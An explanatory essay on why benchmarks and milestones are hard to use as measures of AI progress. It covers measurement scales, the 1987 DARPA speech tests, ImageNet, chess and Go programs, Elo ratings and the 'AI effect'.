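# Measuring progress in artificial intelligence: why benchmarks and milestones are hard to use

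## What would a measure of progress in AI have to do?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is growth in machines' ability to do tasks that people use their minds for, such as recognising speech, translating a text or playing chess. Researchers want to measure it to find out which methods work, and funders and governments want to know what their money has bought and what to prepare for. For about seventy years, most of the evidence has come from single feats and scores on standard tests, neither of which is easy to turn into a measure of progress.

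A *milestone* is a single feat that people take as a sign of progress. The OECD's survey *On evaluating artificial intelligence systems* gives the well-known example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the reigning world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation, is also a milestone as most people use it.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the philosophers of science Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) use the example of MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. A system has to name the digit in each image, and its score is the share it names correctly.

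A *human baseline* is the human performance that researchers compare a system's score with. If people who transcribe a set of telephone calls get 95 words in 100 right, the baseline for a speech recogniser on those calls is 95%.

A *forecast* is a prediction of when machines will reach some milestone or score. Early forecasts were often just promises. Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that in 1966 the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Researchers of the period made similar promises about translation and object recognition, and fell far short of them.

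### Order, distance and an end point

Someone who asks about progress in AI may want to know which of two systems is better today, how much systems have improved over the past ten or thirty years, or how far they are from human ability. People often use one chart of rising scores to answer all three questions, but a chart that shows which system is better may be useless for answering the other two.

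The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to their numbers preserve the information in them. Finishing places in a race form an *ordinal* scale. They show who beat whom but not by how much, so a winning margin of one second and a margin of one minute produce the same list. One could relabel the first three places 1, 10 and 500 without losing information, because an ordinal scale records only order.

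A thermometer gives an *interval* scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30. The only harmless way to change the numbers on such a scale is x′ = ax + b, with a above zero, as in the conversion to Fahrenheit (multiply by 1.8 and add 32). This preserves comparisons between differences, so if Tuesday warmed up twice as much as Monday in Celsius, it did so in Fahrenheit too. It does not preserve ratios of the readings themselves. A temperature of 20 degrees Celsius is not "twice as hot" as 10, because the zero is a convention, and the same two temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Saying that one amount is twice another requires a *ratio* scale, which has a true zero, such as length or elapsed time.

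We can rank two systems without knowing how much better one is than the other. If one system correctly answers 80% of a set of arithmetic problems and another answers 70%, the first is probably better at arithmetic, even if we don't know how much difference in ability a percentage point represents.

Judging whether progress is steady, accelerating or stalling requires some reason to think that equal steps in a score are equal steps in ability, and that the steps were the same size ten years ago. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20 to 40 in one five-year period and from 40 to 60 in the next. Progress looks steady. But if the scores are only ordinal, they show which systems are better but not by how much, so their squares are an equally good record. The squares are 400, 1,600 and 3,600, which gives gains of 1,200 and then 2,000, and progress seems to speed up. With square roots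 (about 4.5, 6.3 and 7.7), it seems to slow down.

The distance to human ability needs a stable unit and a defined end point as well. The natural way to express it is as a fraction:

share of the distance covered = (level now − level at the start) ÷ (human level − level at the start)

Water that has warmed from 20 to 60 degrees Celsius is halfway to boiling at 100. The same calculation in Fahrenheit, from 68 through 140 to 212, also gives one half, so it needs only an interval scale, not a true zero. But it does require knowing the boiling point. For AI, the endpoint is human-level performance, which depends on whose performance counts (an average adult's, a specialist's, or the best anyone has managed) and on how much time and help the person gets. If a system's score has risen from 20 to 60 on a test where average people score 70 and experts 95, it has covered 80% of the distance to the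 average person and 53% of the distance to the expert.

Benchmark scores are usually better evidence of which system is more able than of how much more able it is. As Lewis (2026) notes in *General capability*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a score of 20% is exactly twice a score of 10%, but people rarely care about the score for its own sake. If one pupil gets six questions out of ten right and another gets four, nobody concludes that the first is 50% better at mathematics. Lewis describes two steps, from the score to the thing tested and from the thing tested to the ability that matters. Both steps can be fairly loose and a higher score will still make higher ability likely. Claims about how much higher the ability is hold only if both steps are close to laws of nature. Sometimes they are, as when a person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional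 sprinter. For most abilities they aren't, and the value of an extra point can vary along the scale in ways that depend on the use. In an autopilot, the last fraction of a percent of reliability may be all that matters. In a system that looks for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero could matter a great deal, and improvements on it rather less.

Lewis concludes that no existing measure of AI has a trustworthy unit. Stevens was less strict about a similar problem in psychology. He thought that most of the widely used scales were ordinal and that intelligence tests were only attempts to approximate interval scales. Strictly, he wrote, one should not compute averages on such scales, but doing so often led to fruitful results, and the averages were wrong only to the extent that the steps on the scale were unequal. For AI too, it seems more useful to ask how large the error is.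 A rough unit may be good enough to measure a large difference over thirty years but useless for deciding whether progress was faster last year than the year before.

One way around the problem is to do without a unit. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another post on the same forum, recommends following key milestones directly instead of collapsing them into an overall number. A milestone has the advantage that a machine has either reached it or not, but a list of milestones and their dates doesn't show the size of the advance between them. For example, Deep Blue won in 1997, and in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a leading professional at the board game Go, by four games to one.

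### Four requirements

To measure progress, a test first has to measure the ability that people name when they quote its score. Psychologists call this construct validity. The OECD survey gives the example of a speech recogniser that comes within a few percentage points of human performance but still cannot understand speech in arbitrary contexts. Its score is a sound measure of transcription but misleading as evidence of understanding.

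The unit also has to keep its meaning over time. A degree Celsius is the same now as it was in 1987, but a percentage point on a test is the same only if the questions, scoring and conditions don't change, and organisers have good reasons to change all of these. The OECD survey notes that competition organisers typically make the tasks harder as a field advances, which keeps the event interesting but makes winning scores from different years hard to compare.

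A measure of progress also has to leave room for scores to rise. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the best methods now reach about 99.87% on the image-recognition test MNIST, or 13 mistakes in 10,000 images, so a further advance in image recognition could hardly improve the score. *RIP classic benchmarks*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes GPQA, a much harder test of graduate-level science questions, as clearly saturated, meaning that the best systems now have scores too similar for the test to separate them. A test can also be too hard. At a 2016 competition on working out what a pronoun refers to, no entrant did well enough in the first round to reach the second.

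It is difficult to keep a benchmark's unit constant while leaving room for scores to rise, because making room means replacing the old questions that the unit depends on.

Finally, the measure has to stay accurate even when developers change their systems to score higher on it. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) cites this law alongside the danger that researchers build models that exploit accidental features of a test's data. Developers' slang for doing this deliberately is "benchmaxxing", which Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) defines as putting high scores first while a model lags at the abilities the benchmarks are meant to measure.

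### How the field came to rely on shared tests

The idea of a common test set is almost as old as AI. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace many of its principles to Bill Highleyman, who in 1959 wrote a doctoral thesis on handwritten characters and sent his data to other researchers. It became the normal way to work because of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research agency of the US defence department, which had paid for much of early AI. After the broken promises and large cuts in government funding, DARPA's staff had to find out whether anyone was making progress at all. In the late 1980s, they introduced what researchers now call the common task method. Every team works on the same narrowly defined problem with the same public data, and an evaluator scores all the results by the same rule on data that the teams have not used to build their systems.

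The speech-recognition tests of March 1987 are a detailed example of the method. Pallett wrote the instructions, *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (1987), at the National Bureau of Standards, the US government's measurement institute. Texas Instruments had recorded speakers reading sentences from a naval vocabulary, and the planners set aside about half of the recordings for building systems and the rest for tests. Two teams, at Carnegie Mellon University and the research company BBN, received the test recordings in the last week of February, shortly before the meeting at which they had to report. The test for systems that had to handle unfamiliar voices used 100 sentences, ten from each of ten speakers.

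Much of Pallett's document consists of rules that make different teams' percentages comparable. A sentence counted as correct only if the system got every word right and added none. Teams had to divide by the total number of sentences, so they couldn't improve their scores by skipping difficult ones. The rules also defined what counted as a word. HONG-KONG was one word, BERING STRAIT was two, and the date 1987 was three. Teams could still use their own scoring software in this first round. A later round also had a standardised scoring convention.

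The reason for withholding the test data is statistical. A benchmark score is an average over the test items, which Freiesleben and Zezulka write, for errors, as

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f is the system, xᵢ is one of n test items, yᵢ is the right answer to it, and ℓ is the penalty for the difference between yᵢ and the system's answer. Researchers want to know the average error on new items of the same kind. The score is a fair estimate of that error if the test items played no part in building the system, are independent draws from the same source as the new items, and are numerous enough. The March 1987 test had barely enough items. With 100 independent sentences and a true success rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 100), or five percentage points. With only ten speakers, the real uncertainty was probably larger, so a lead of a few points meant little.

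The first condition was hard to meet from the start. Pallett forbade the teams to tune their systems by repeatedly running the test sentences. But he allowed repeated runs to show the effect of different techniques, and admitted that this amounted to training on the test. Both teams also had all 2,200 written sentences that the test was drawn from. In some cases they had fitted their systems' grammars, the rules about which words can follow which, to those sentences.

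Still, the tests gave the field comparable results and visible failures, both of which it had lacked. Percentages from different laboratories now referred to the same recordings and the same definition of an error. The 1987 programme also included live sessions in which visitors read sentences aloud, waiting for the machine to recognise each one before going on. The plan allowed 30 minutes for 30 sentences, but the systems got through only three to five. A demonstration arranged by the developers themselves would probably not have produced that figure.

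Accounts differ on what followed. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) says that the most advanced AI did no better than "dumb" statistical methods on the 1987 benchmark, and that this helped cause a 25-year slump in interest and funding. Freiesleben and Zezulka say the funding cuts came before the shared tests, and credit the tests with helping to move the field from hand-written rules to machine learning, in which systems find patterns in data. Their order of events fits Pallett's papers better, since the papers include notes for further rounds of DARPA speech tests up to October 1989.

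Over the next two decades the method spread through machine learning. Its most famous result came from ImageNet, a benchmark in which systems learn from about 1.2 million images to sort photographs into set categories such as "golden retriever" or "minibus". The ImageNet competition ran from 2010 to 2017, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, beat the other entrants by a wide margin. (A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets using examples.) *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025), a study of how researchers responded to the shift to deep learning (the use of networks with many layers), treats AlexNet's presentation that December as the shift's widely acknowledged starting point.

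ImageNet mattered because it helped convince researchers who doubted deep learning. In the collection of interviews *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that deep learning carried a stigma, and that minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark the community broadly understood. He thinks that without such benchmarks the change might have come many years later or not at all. This is one participant's judgement and can't be tested, but it is plausible, because sceptics did not have to trust AlexNet's makers to choose the images or score the results fairly. Sceptics could also see that the new method had beaten the old ones without knowing what a percentage point on ImageNet was worth or how far the winner was from human sight.

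*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticism of benchmarks, reports Koch and Peterson's argument that benchmarks favoured deep learning partly because its scores rise reliably with scale, and that other approaches faded quickly after about 2014. If researchers can publish in the best venues only by beating the current top score, the safe choice is to make a small improvement to a method that already works.

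## Why were chess and Go chosen as milestones, and what did winning show?

Chess gave AI researchers a way to test their programs decades before DARPA introduced shared benchmarks. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950), Claude Shannon gave four reasons for starting with chess. The allowed moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. The problem is neither trivial nor too hard to solve satisfactorily. People generally believe that skilful play takes thinking, so a successful program would force them either to accept that machines can think or to narrow their definition of thinking. Finally, a game of separate moves on separate squares suits a digital computer. In a popular article, *A Chess-Playing Machine*, Shannon added that playing against a human would give a clear measure of a machine's ability "in this type of reasoning".

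Shannon thought chess itself was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped the methods would carry over to other problems, such as designing electrical filters, routing telephone calls, translating languages, doing symbolic mathematics or orchestrating a melody.

Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the early chess programs, wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The sentence comes from their paper on chess programs and complexity, which the Chess Programming Wiki's *Allen Newell* dates to 1958. The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, instead cites it from a 1973 paper by Simon and William Chase. In 1958 no program played well, and nobody knew what kind of machine would eventually win.

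Shannon's hope could come true even if the larger claim is false, because a method that wins at chess might be useful in many other fields without giving any program anything like a human intellect. A program might also win by a method that is useful for nothing else. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how the winning program chooses its moves.

### How a chess program chooses a move

A computer could in principle play chess perfectly by following every possible sequence of moves to the end of the game, then working backwards to find the moves that force a win. Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. A player has about 30 legal moves in a typical position, so one move by each side gives about 1,000 possibilities, and 40 moves by each side give about 10¹²⁰. A machine that checked one sequence every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

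A program therefore has to stop after a few moves and estimate who is ahead. Shannon's estimate mostly counts pieces. Without its smaller terms, for weak pawns and freedom of movement, it is

f = total value of White's pieces − total value of Black's pieces

A queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. The king is worth 200 so that it outweighs everything else on the board combined. A positive result means White is ahead.

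*Minimax* is the rule for choosing a move from these estimates. White wants a high score and Black wants a low one, so the program assumes that Black will always choose the reply that is worst for White. Shannon illustrated the rule with three possible moves for White and three replies to each. After Black's best replies, White's moves were worth +1, −7 and −6. The nine scores in this table are made up but give the same three values.

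| White's move | Scores after each of Black's replies | Score after Black's best reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | +3, +1, +5 | +1 |
| B | −7, +2, +4 | −7 |
| C | +4, −6, +8 | −6 |

White should play A. Move C could lead to +8, the best score in the table, but only if Black makes a mistake. To look further ahead, the program adds White's answers to each reply, then Black's answers to those, and so on. It scores only the positions at the end and works back to the start, taking the lowest score on Black's turns and the highest on White's.

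*Alpha-beta pruning* finds the same move with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table row by row, from left to right. After the first row, White is guaranteed +1 by playing move A. Black's first reply to move B gives −7, so B is worse than A whatever the other two replies would give, and the program skips them. The first reply to move C gives +4, so C could still be better than A, and the program tries the next reply. This gives −6, so the program skips the last reply, having scored six positions instead of nine.

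Alpha-beta pruning saves far more work in a real game. According to an essay by the Computer History Museum, chess has up to 38 legal moves a turn, and pruning can cut the number a program has to follow to six, or sometimes three. At six moves a turn, looking ahead two moves by each side involves about 1,300 positions instead of 2.1 million.

Even so, Shannon expected a program that examined every move to a fixed depth to be slow and weak. Looking ahead three moves by each side would produce about a billion positions, which would take more than 16 minutes to examine at a million a second. He preferred a selective program that followed only the promising moves, as people do. In an experiment he cited, a chess master who thought aloud while choosing a move considered 44 positions. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, most programmers shared his preference until the 1970s,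 when faster computers and better algorithms made exhaustive search the stronger method.

Selective programs sometimes ignored good moves because their rules of thumb were wrong, and faster computers didn't fix this. Some of the best moves in chess look bad at first, such as giving up a queen to force checkmate. An exhaustive program finds such a move without any insight if the benefit comes within the number of moves it looks ahead.

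### How winning became the aim

When the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod had to justify using expensive computer time for chess, he called the game the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study. Ensmenger dates the remark to 1965, while the AI pioneer John McCarthy (1990), in *Chess as the Drosophila of AI*, recalled that it was probably 1966. Geneticists study fruit flies because they are convenient, not to breed better ones. *Some Drosophilae of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1989) explains that elephants are more useful animals, but a laboratory can keep a thousand flies in a bottle and breed a new generation in two weeks. Chess was supposed to be a similarly convenient way to study thought.

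Ensmenger argues that the rules of chess alone don't explain why researchers chose it, since draughts, Nim and Go also have clear rules and definite results. But chess players had spent a century building resources that researchers could use immediately. Their standard notation made thousands of past games easy to feed to a machine. They also had books of openings and endgames, tournaments with procedures for settling disputes, and numerical ratings for every serious player. In the West, chess also had prestige as a sign of intelligence, and in the 1950s and 1960s computer companies looked for chess players when they hired programmers.

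Chess programmers could show progress every year, unlike people working on language or logical deduction. In 1967 the program MacHack Six became the first to beat a person in official tournament play. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had mocked the chess programs of the day in a broad attack on AI, so researchers arranged for him to play MacHack, and he lost. Ensmenger points out that the result had no bearing on Dreyfus's larger argument, since he had never claimed to be a good player.

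Minimax suited this competition well. It was easy to program (a 1976 version used only 1,024 bytes of memory), it still worked when parts of the program were crude, and it became stronger with every new generation of computers. After Chess 4.0, a minimax program with alpha-beta pruning, won the American computer championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost entirely abandoned selective search. In 1980 the Fredkin Prize offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a reigning world champion. The rewards were for winning, and exhaustive search was the surest way to win. Koch and Peterson complain that later benchmarks favour small improvements to whatever already works, and the same complaint applies to computer chess.

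McCarthy had hoped to learn about intelligence from chess, and he was disappointed. In *AI as Sport*, a 1997 review in *Science*, he wrote that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have produced some science, but mainly "very fast fruit flies". He described three human techniques that tournament programs had dropped or never had. People consider only a few promising moves. They don't reconsider a move from scratch if it has already failed in a similar position. They also divide the board into areas, study each mostly separately, and then consider how the areas affect one another. McCarthy suggested imagining chess on a board 8 squares deep and 32 wide, where people would play almost as well as before, but a program that relied on exhaustive search would have too many moves to look far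 ahead.

McCarthy had already complained in 1989, before a machine beat the world champion, that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. He didn't blame the game itself, and he listed several researchers who had used chess to study thinking. Barbara Liskov, for example, showed that chess books teach some endgames less as a procedure for winning than as a way to tell whether one position is better than another. Such work didn't win tournaments, and it got little attention. To change what tournaments rewarded, McCarthy proposed admitting only programs that used very little computation.

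### Elo ratings

The rating system that made chess so attractive is also the best thing about it as a measure. It is named after the physicist Arpad Elo, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in the 1960s. The difference between two players' ratings gives a prediction of the result. If player A has the rating Ra and player B the rating Rb, A's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400))

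with 1 for a win and a half for a draw. Equal ratings give 0.5. If A has 200 points more than B, the exponent is −0.5, and E is 1/(1 + 0.316), or about 0.76. A should get about 76 points from 100 games.

After each event, the system corrects the ratings by comparing results with predictions:

new rating = old rating + k × (actual score − expected score)

The number k sets how quickly ratings change. With k at 20, a player who scores 9 in ten games when expected to score 7.6 gains 28 points.

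A lead of 200 rating points should therefore produce the same results between two beginners as between two champions, whereas a percentage point on a test has no such fixed meaning. People can also check the formula against results. If A scores 0.76 against B, and B scores 0.76 against C, A is 400 points above C and should score 0.91 against C. If A doesn't, one number per player isn't enough to describe how well these players play. In Stevens's terms, Elo ratings are an attempt at an interval scale, so a player rated 2,000 isn't twice as good as one rated 1,000.

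The longest continuous record of chess computer ratings comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another. Its list covers 155,019 games by 397 computers since 1984, according to *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post on the forum LessWrong. AI Impacts, a research project on the history and future of AI, used the list in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The article *Computer Chess*, in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's, gives ratings for the leading research machines from around 1990.

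| Year | Program | Rating | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Alex Bernstein's program | about 800 | AI Impacts, from Hans Moravec |
| Early 1980s | Cray Blitz | master level, about 2,200 | Ensmenger; Dr. Dobb's for the level |
| About 1993 | Deep Thought II | over 2,550 | Dr. Dobb's |
| 1997 | Deep Blue | none, as it played too few games | Ensmenger |
| 2006 | Rybka 1.2 | 2,902 | AI Impacts, from the Swedish list |
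| 2020 | Highest-rated program in July | 3,558 | AI Impacts, from the Swedish list |

Chess programs' ratings rose steadily, by about 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006 and about 47 a year from then until 2020. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for sudden jumps between 1984 and 2018. The largest, in 2008, equalled about four years of progress at the usual rate.

Steady gains in rating required exponential growth in computing power. Dr. Dobb's reports estimates that looking one turn further ahead raises a weak program's rating by as much as 250 points, but that a program above master level gains only about 100. If each extra turn multiplies the number of positions by six, as in the museum's example of alpha-beta pruning, and computers double in speed every two years, then faster hardware allows an extra turn about every five years. That gives 20 to 50 points a year. The observed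 rate is close to the upper figure and about twice the lower one.

Better software probably supplied much of the rest. AI Impacts summarises a 2013 study of six fields, including chess, in which gains from better algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware. Deep Blue may have been an exception in the series. The Computer History Museum says that it used mostly the same software techniques as programs from 20 years earlier, and won mainly because it was faster.

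This is among the best long-running series of measurements in AI because it meets most of the requirements for a measure of progress. The unit has a stable meaning, the scale doesn't stop at the best human player, and a program can't prepare for a fixed list of questions because its opponents keep changing. According to the Dr. Dobb's article, speech, robotics and common sense had no such ready-made scale, and defining one would be part of the problem.

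The series has technical faults. Ratings show only differences between players who are linked by games. People and programs seldom play each other, so the level of the Swedish list relative to human ratings is uncertain. If that level is off by 100 points, the date when programs overtook people is off by about two years. Ratings from different lists can't be compared directly either. Stockfish 14 is rated 3,745 on a separate list for fast games, which is 187 points above the best program on the Swedish list of 2020, but it is not necessarily 187 points stronger. The records are also fragile. Our World in Data (2024), whose chart of computer ratings starts in 1985, had to copy the figures up to 2019 by hand from a video because they were not available in any other form.

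A larger problem is that the series measures only chess. A program with a rating of 3,558 can't play draughts, read a newspaper or explain why its move was good, and even careful use of the ratings wouldn't show how close it was to doing any of these things.

### What Deep Blue's victory added

IBM's Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess, and it could examine about 200 million positions a second. Kasparov had beaten its predecessor, Deep Thought, in 1989. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997) recounts that the team spent seven years preparing for another match. Kasparov won that match too, in 1996, but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ games to 2½. IBM dismantled the machine soon afterwards.

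Six games are very weak evidence about which player is stronger. A player who is 100 points weaker has an expected score of 0.36 per game. If every game ended in a win or a loss, such a player would still win a six-game match about one time in eight. AI Impacts notes that the result doesn't show Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. On the Swedish list, the best program didn't pass Kasparov's rating of 2,851 until 2006. That list consists of programs on ordinary computers, so it is quite possible that Deep Blue, which ran on special hardware, reached his level nine years earlier, but the match alone isn't enough evidence to tell.

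IBM's 1997 victory over Kasparov proved that a machine could beat the world champion under tournament conditions, which some people had thought impossible in principle. It added little to what ratings already showed about the strength of chess programs. Programs had been improving at about the same rate for decades and continued to do so afterwards, but anyone who followed only the milestone would have seen no progress for 40 years and then a sudden breakthrough. The victory came in 1997 because IBM then had a machine near Kasparov's level and was willing to pay for a match.

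### Go: a game that search alone could not win

After Deep Blue, researchers who wanted a better test turned to Go. Two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Ensmenger reported in 2011 that the best programs played only at the level of an advanced amateur. He also reported the hope that Go would lead to more general theories, because the methods that had won at chess didn't work on it.

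Go was hard for computers partly because it allows so many moves. The first player can choose from 361 opening moves, and a typical position allows about 250. Two moves by each side lead to about 4 billion positions, compared with 2 million in chess.

The other obstacle was that nobody had a simple way to tell who was ahead in Go. Counting pieces gives a rough idea in chess, but in Go all stones are alike, and whether a group is useful or already lost may depend on a fight many moves later. This also makes alpha-beta pruning less effective, because pruning saves the most work when the program tries good moves first, and recognising good moves requires some idea of which positions are good. McCarthy thought that Go programs were weak because they couldn't divide the board into separate fights as human players do.

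*Monte Carlo tree search*, which programmers developed in 2006, gets round the missing estimate. To judge a position, the program plays many quick, partly random games from it to the end and counts how many it wins. It doesn't share these games equally among the possible moves. In a common version, it next tries the move with the highest value of

w/n + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times it has tried the move, w is the number of wins that followed, N is the total number of trials, and c sets how adventurous the program is. The first term favours moves that have done well, and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose that out of 100 trials, one move has won 48 of 80 and another 10 of 20. With c at 1, the first gets 0.60 + 0.24 = 0.84 and the second gets 0.50 + 0.48 = 0.98. The program tries the second move next, although it has won less often, because 20 trials say little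 about it. This method made programs into strong amateurs, but professionals still beat them unless the program had a head start of several stones.

AlphaGo, from the company DeepMind, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. One network learned which moves a strong player would consider from records of human games, then improved by playing against versions of itself. This reduced the number of moves the program had to follow. Another network learned to estimate the chance of winning from a position, so the program didn't have to rely on random games alone to judge it. Earlier Go programs had lacked both abilities, and AlphaGo acquired them through learning rather than from rules that programmers wrote. With them, it beat Lee Sedol in 2016 while examining far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

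AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. In each game it beat one of the strongest existing programs. In chess it examined roughly a thousandth as many positions per second as its opponent, Stockfish. The same learning method worked for all three games, whereas Deep Blue relied on chess chips that are of no use for Go. However, DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the network for chess can't play Go.

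Researchers later found serious blind spots in Go programs far stronger than any person. They trained opponents to find a program's mistakes, and these opponents beat it in most games, even though human amateurs could beat the opponents. People could also learn the winning strategy and use it themselves. An Elo rating can't represent this, because the formula gives a player an expected score of 0.997 against any opponent rated 1,000 points lower. The programs were still strong, since their wins against professionals were real and the researchers had to search hard for the mistakes. But human experts do not usually lose to beginners because of one unfamiliar plan, so the finding shows that a program can beat champions without the understanding of the game that a champion would need to play so well.

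### Could only a general intelligence have won?

The argument that made chess and Go milestones for AI as a whole was roughly that champion-level play takes planning, judgement and imagination, and that people with these abilities can use them for many other things. On this reasoning, a machine that plays at champion level must be generally intelligent, or well on the way.

Inferring wider ability from skill at chess is reasonable for people, who all have the same kind of brain and little time to practise. A company that hires a good chess player as a programmer assumes that some of what makes the person good at chess will also help with programming. It may be wrong, but both skills would at least depend on the same mind. A machine can play chess well without being able to program. The Computer History Museum reports that Deep Blue's makers did not call it intelligent, and said that if the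 building were on fire, Kasparov would have the sense to run out while the machine would stay where it was.

Probability shows how much the existence of another route matters. For someone who wonders whether a winning machine is generally intelligent,

odds after the win = odds before × (chance that a general machine would win ÷ chance that a narrow machine would win)

The same chess victory could look like strong evidence of general intelligence in advance and weak evidence afterwards, when people could see how the machine worked. Suppose, using invented numbers, that in 1958 someone gave a generally intelligent machine a 90% chance of beating the champion one day and a narrow chess program a 5% chance. A win would then multiply the odds that the machine was generally intelligent by 18. By the 1990s it was clear that a narrow program would win once it was fast enough. If its chance is also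 90%, a win leaves the odds unchanged. Many people did dismiss chess as mere computation after the machine won.

This objection is strong only if a narrow machine that does the task is practical to build, since one can imagine such a machine for any milestone. Shannon described an extreme one for chess, a dictionary that lists the right move for every possible position, but it would need about 10⁴³ entries, so nobody could build it. A narrow chess machine did prove practical with a few hundred special chips. A task that changes unpredictably, or that combines many different abilities, is better evidence of general intelligence because a narrow solution would be harder to build.

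Winning at chess seemed better evidence of progress in AI than it was, partly because people judged the game's difficulty by how hard they find it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed what is now called Moravec's paradox: it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and movement. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Our ancestors had hundreds of millions of years to become good at seeing and moving, so we do these things without noticing how difficult they are. Abstract reasoning is recent, and it feels hard because we are bad at it. On his account, a machine that beats people at chess has surpassed them at something they do poorly.

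The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that Moravec's paradox can predict which problems will be hard for machines, and thinks it instead describes which problems AI researchers consider worth working on. He has a point, since nobody would hold a contest in a task that is easy for both people and machines, and machines have since become good at some perceptual tasks, such as sorting photographs. But the case against using chess as a measure of general intelligence holds without Moravec's explanation, because it rests only on the fact that human effort is a poor guide to how much work a machine will need. Chess is itself a good example, since de Groot's master considered 44 positions and Deep Blue examined more than four million times as many every second.

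The strongest argument for games as milestones is that the methods developed for Go transferred to other problems. Training a program through play against itself, with neural networks to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, also worked for chess and shogi with little change. DeepMind later adapted AlphaZero to search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers), and combined the same approach with a language model to prove statements from mathematical olympiads. Even chess contributed some lasting techniques. The Computer History Museum notes that search remains a basic tool of computing, for example in planning routes, though much of the work on search did not depend on chess.

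The method that won at Go transferred to problems where a computer can generate as many practice attempts as it needs and check each one reliably. It can check who has won a game of Go, whether two tables of numbers have been multiplied correctly, and whether every step of a formal proof follows. Few of the jobs that people do are like this. A program can't argue a million practice cases before a real jury, or find out at once whether medical advice was good. Without a quick and reliable check, the method loses what made it so strong at Go. Translation, which was on Shannon's list in 1950, improved mainly through learning from large collections of human text, and hardly at all through game-playing search.

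Shannon's hope that work on chess would lead to methods useful elsewhere held up better than the claim that a chess machine would reach the core of human intellect. Researchers did find such a method in games, though it took them more than 60 years and a second game, Go. They had to try the method on other problems to establish that it was useful elsewhere, because the match against Lee Sedol, however decisive, could not show this.

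## Do people change the standard for machine intelligence once it is met, and are they wrong to?

Shannon wrote in 1950 that people faced with a skilful chess machine would have to either admit that thinking could be mechanised or "further restrict" their concept of thinking. The word "further" suggests he thought they had already done so, perhaps when calculating machines took over arithmetic.

Many people have narrowed the definition of intelligence after machines met it. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts that chess was a symbol of thinking until Deep Blue's victory in 1997, and then suddenly mattered less in discussions of intelligence.

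Shannon left out a third possibility, which is to keep the concept of thinking and decide that chess was poor evidence for it. A doctor stops using a blood test if it comes back positive for healthy patients, but she doesn't change what she means by the disease. Similarly, someone who gave up on chess as a test after learning that fast search was enough to win may still mean the same thing by "thinking". An observer would find this hard to tell apart from narrowing the concept, because in both cases the person stops treating chess as a sign of thought.

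### The AI effect

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once machines have it. Pamela McCorduck, who wrote the history *Machines Who Think*, called it an "odd paradox" that AI's successes become part of other fields, leaving AI researchers with only the unsolved problems. A well-known short version, "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet", is called Tesler's theorem, after the computer scientist Larry Tesler. The roboticist Rodney Brooks complained in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they dismiss it as "just computation".

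These remarks partly describe a change of label. Reading printed text and recognising speech were once central problems in AI, but people began calling them ordinary engineering once the products worked. Researchers themselves avoided the term "AI" in periods when it had a poor reputation. Neither change required anyone to revise their view of intelligence. Brooks's complaint is more serious because it implies that people stop crediting a machine with intelligence as soon as they hear how it works, however well it performed. But all three were close to the field and had reason to feel that it got too little credit, and their anecdotes leave out the cases in which people kept their standard.

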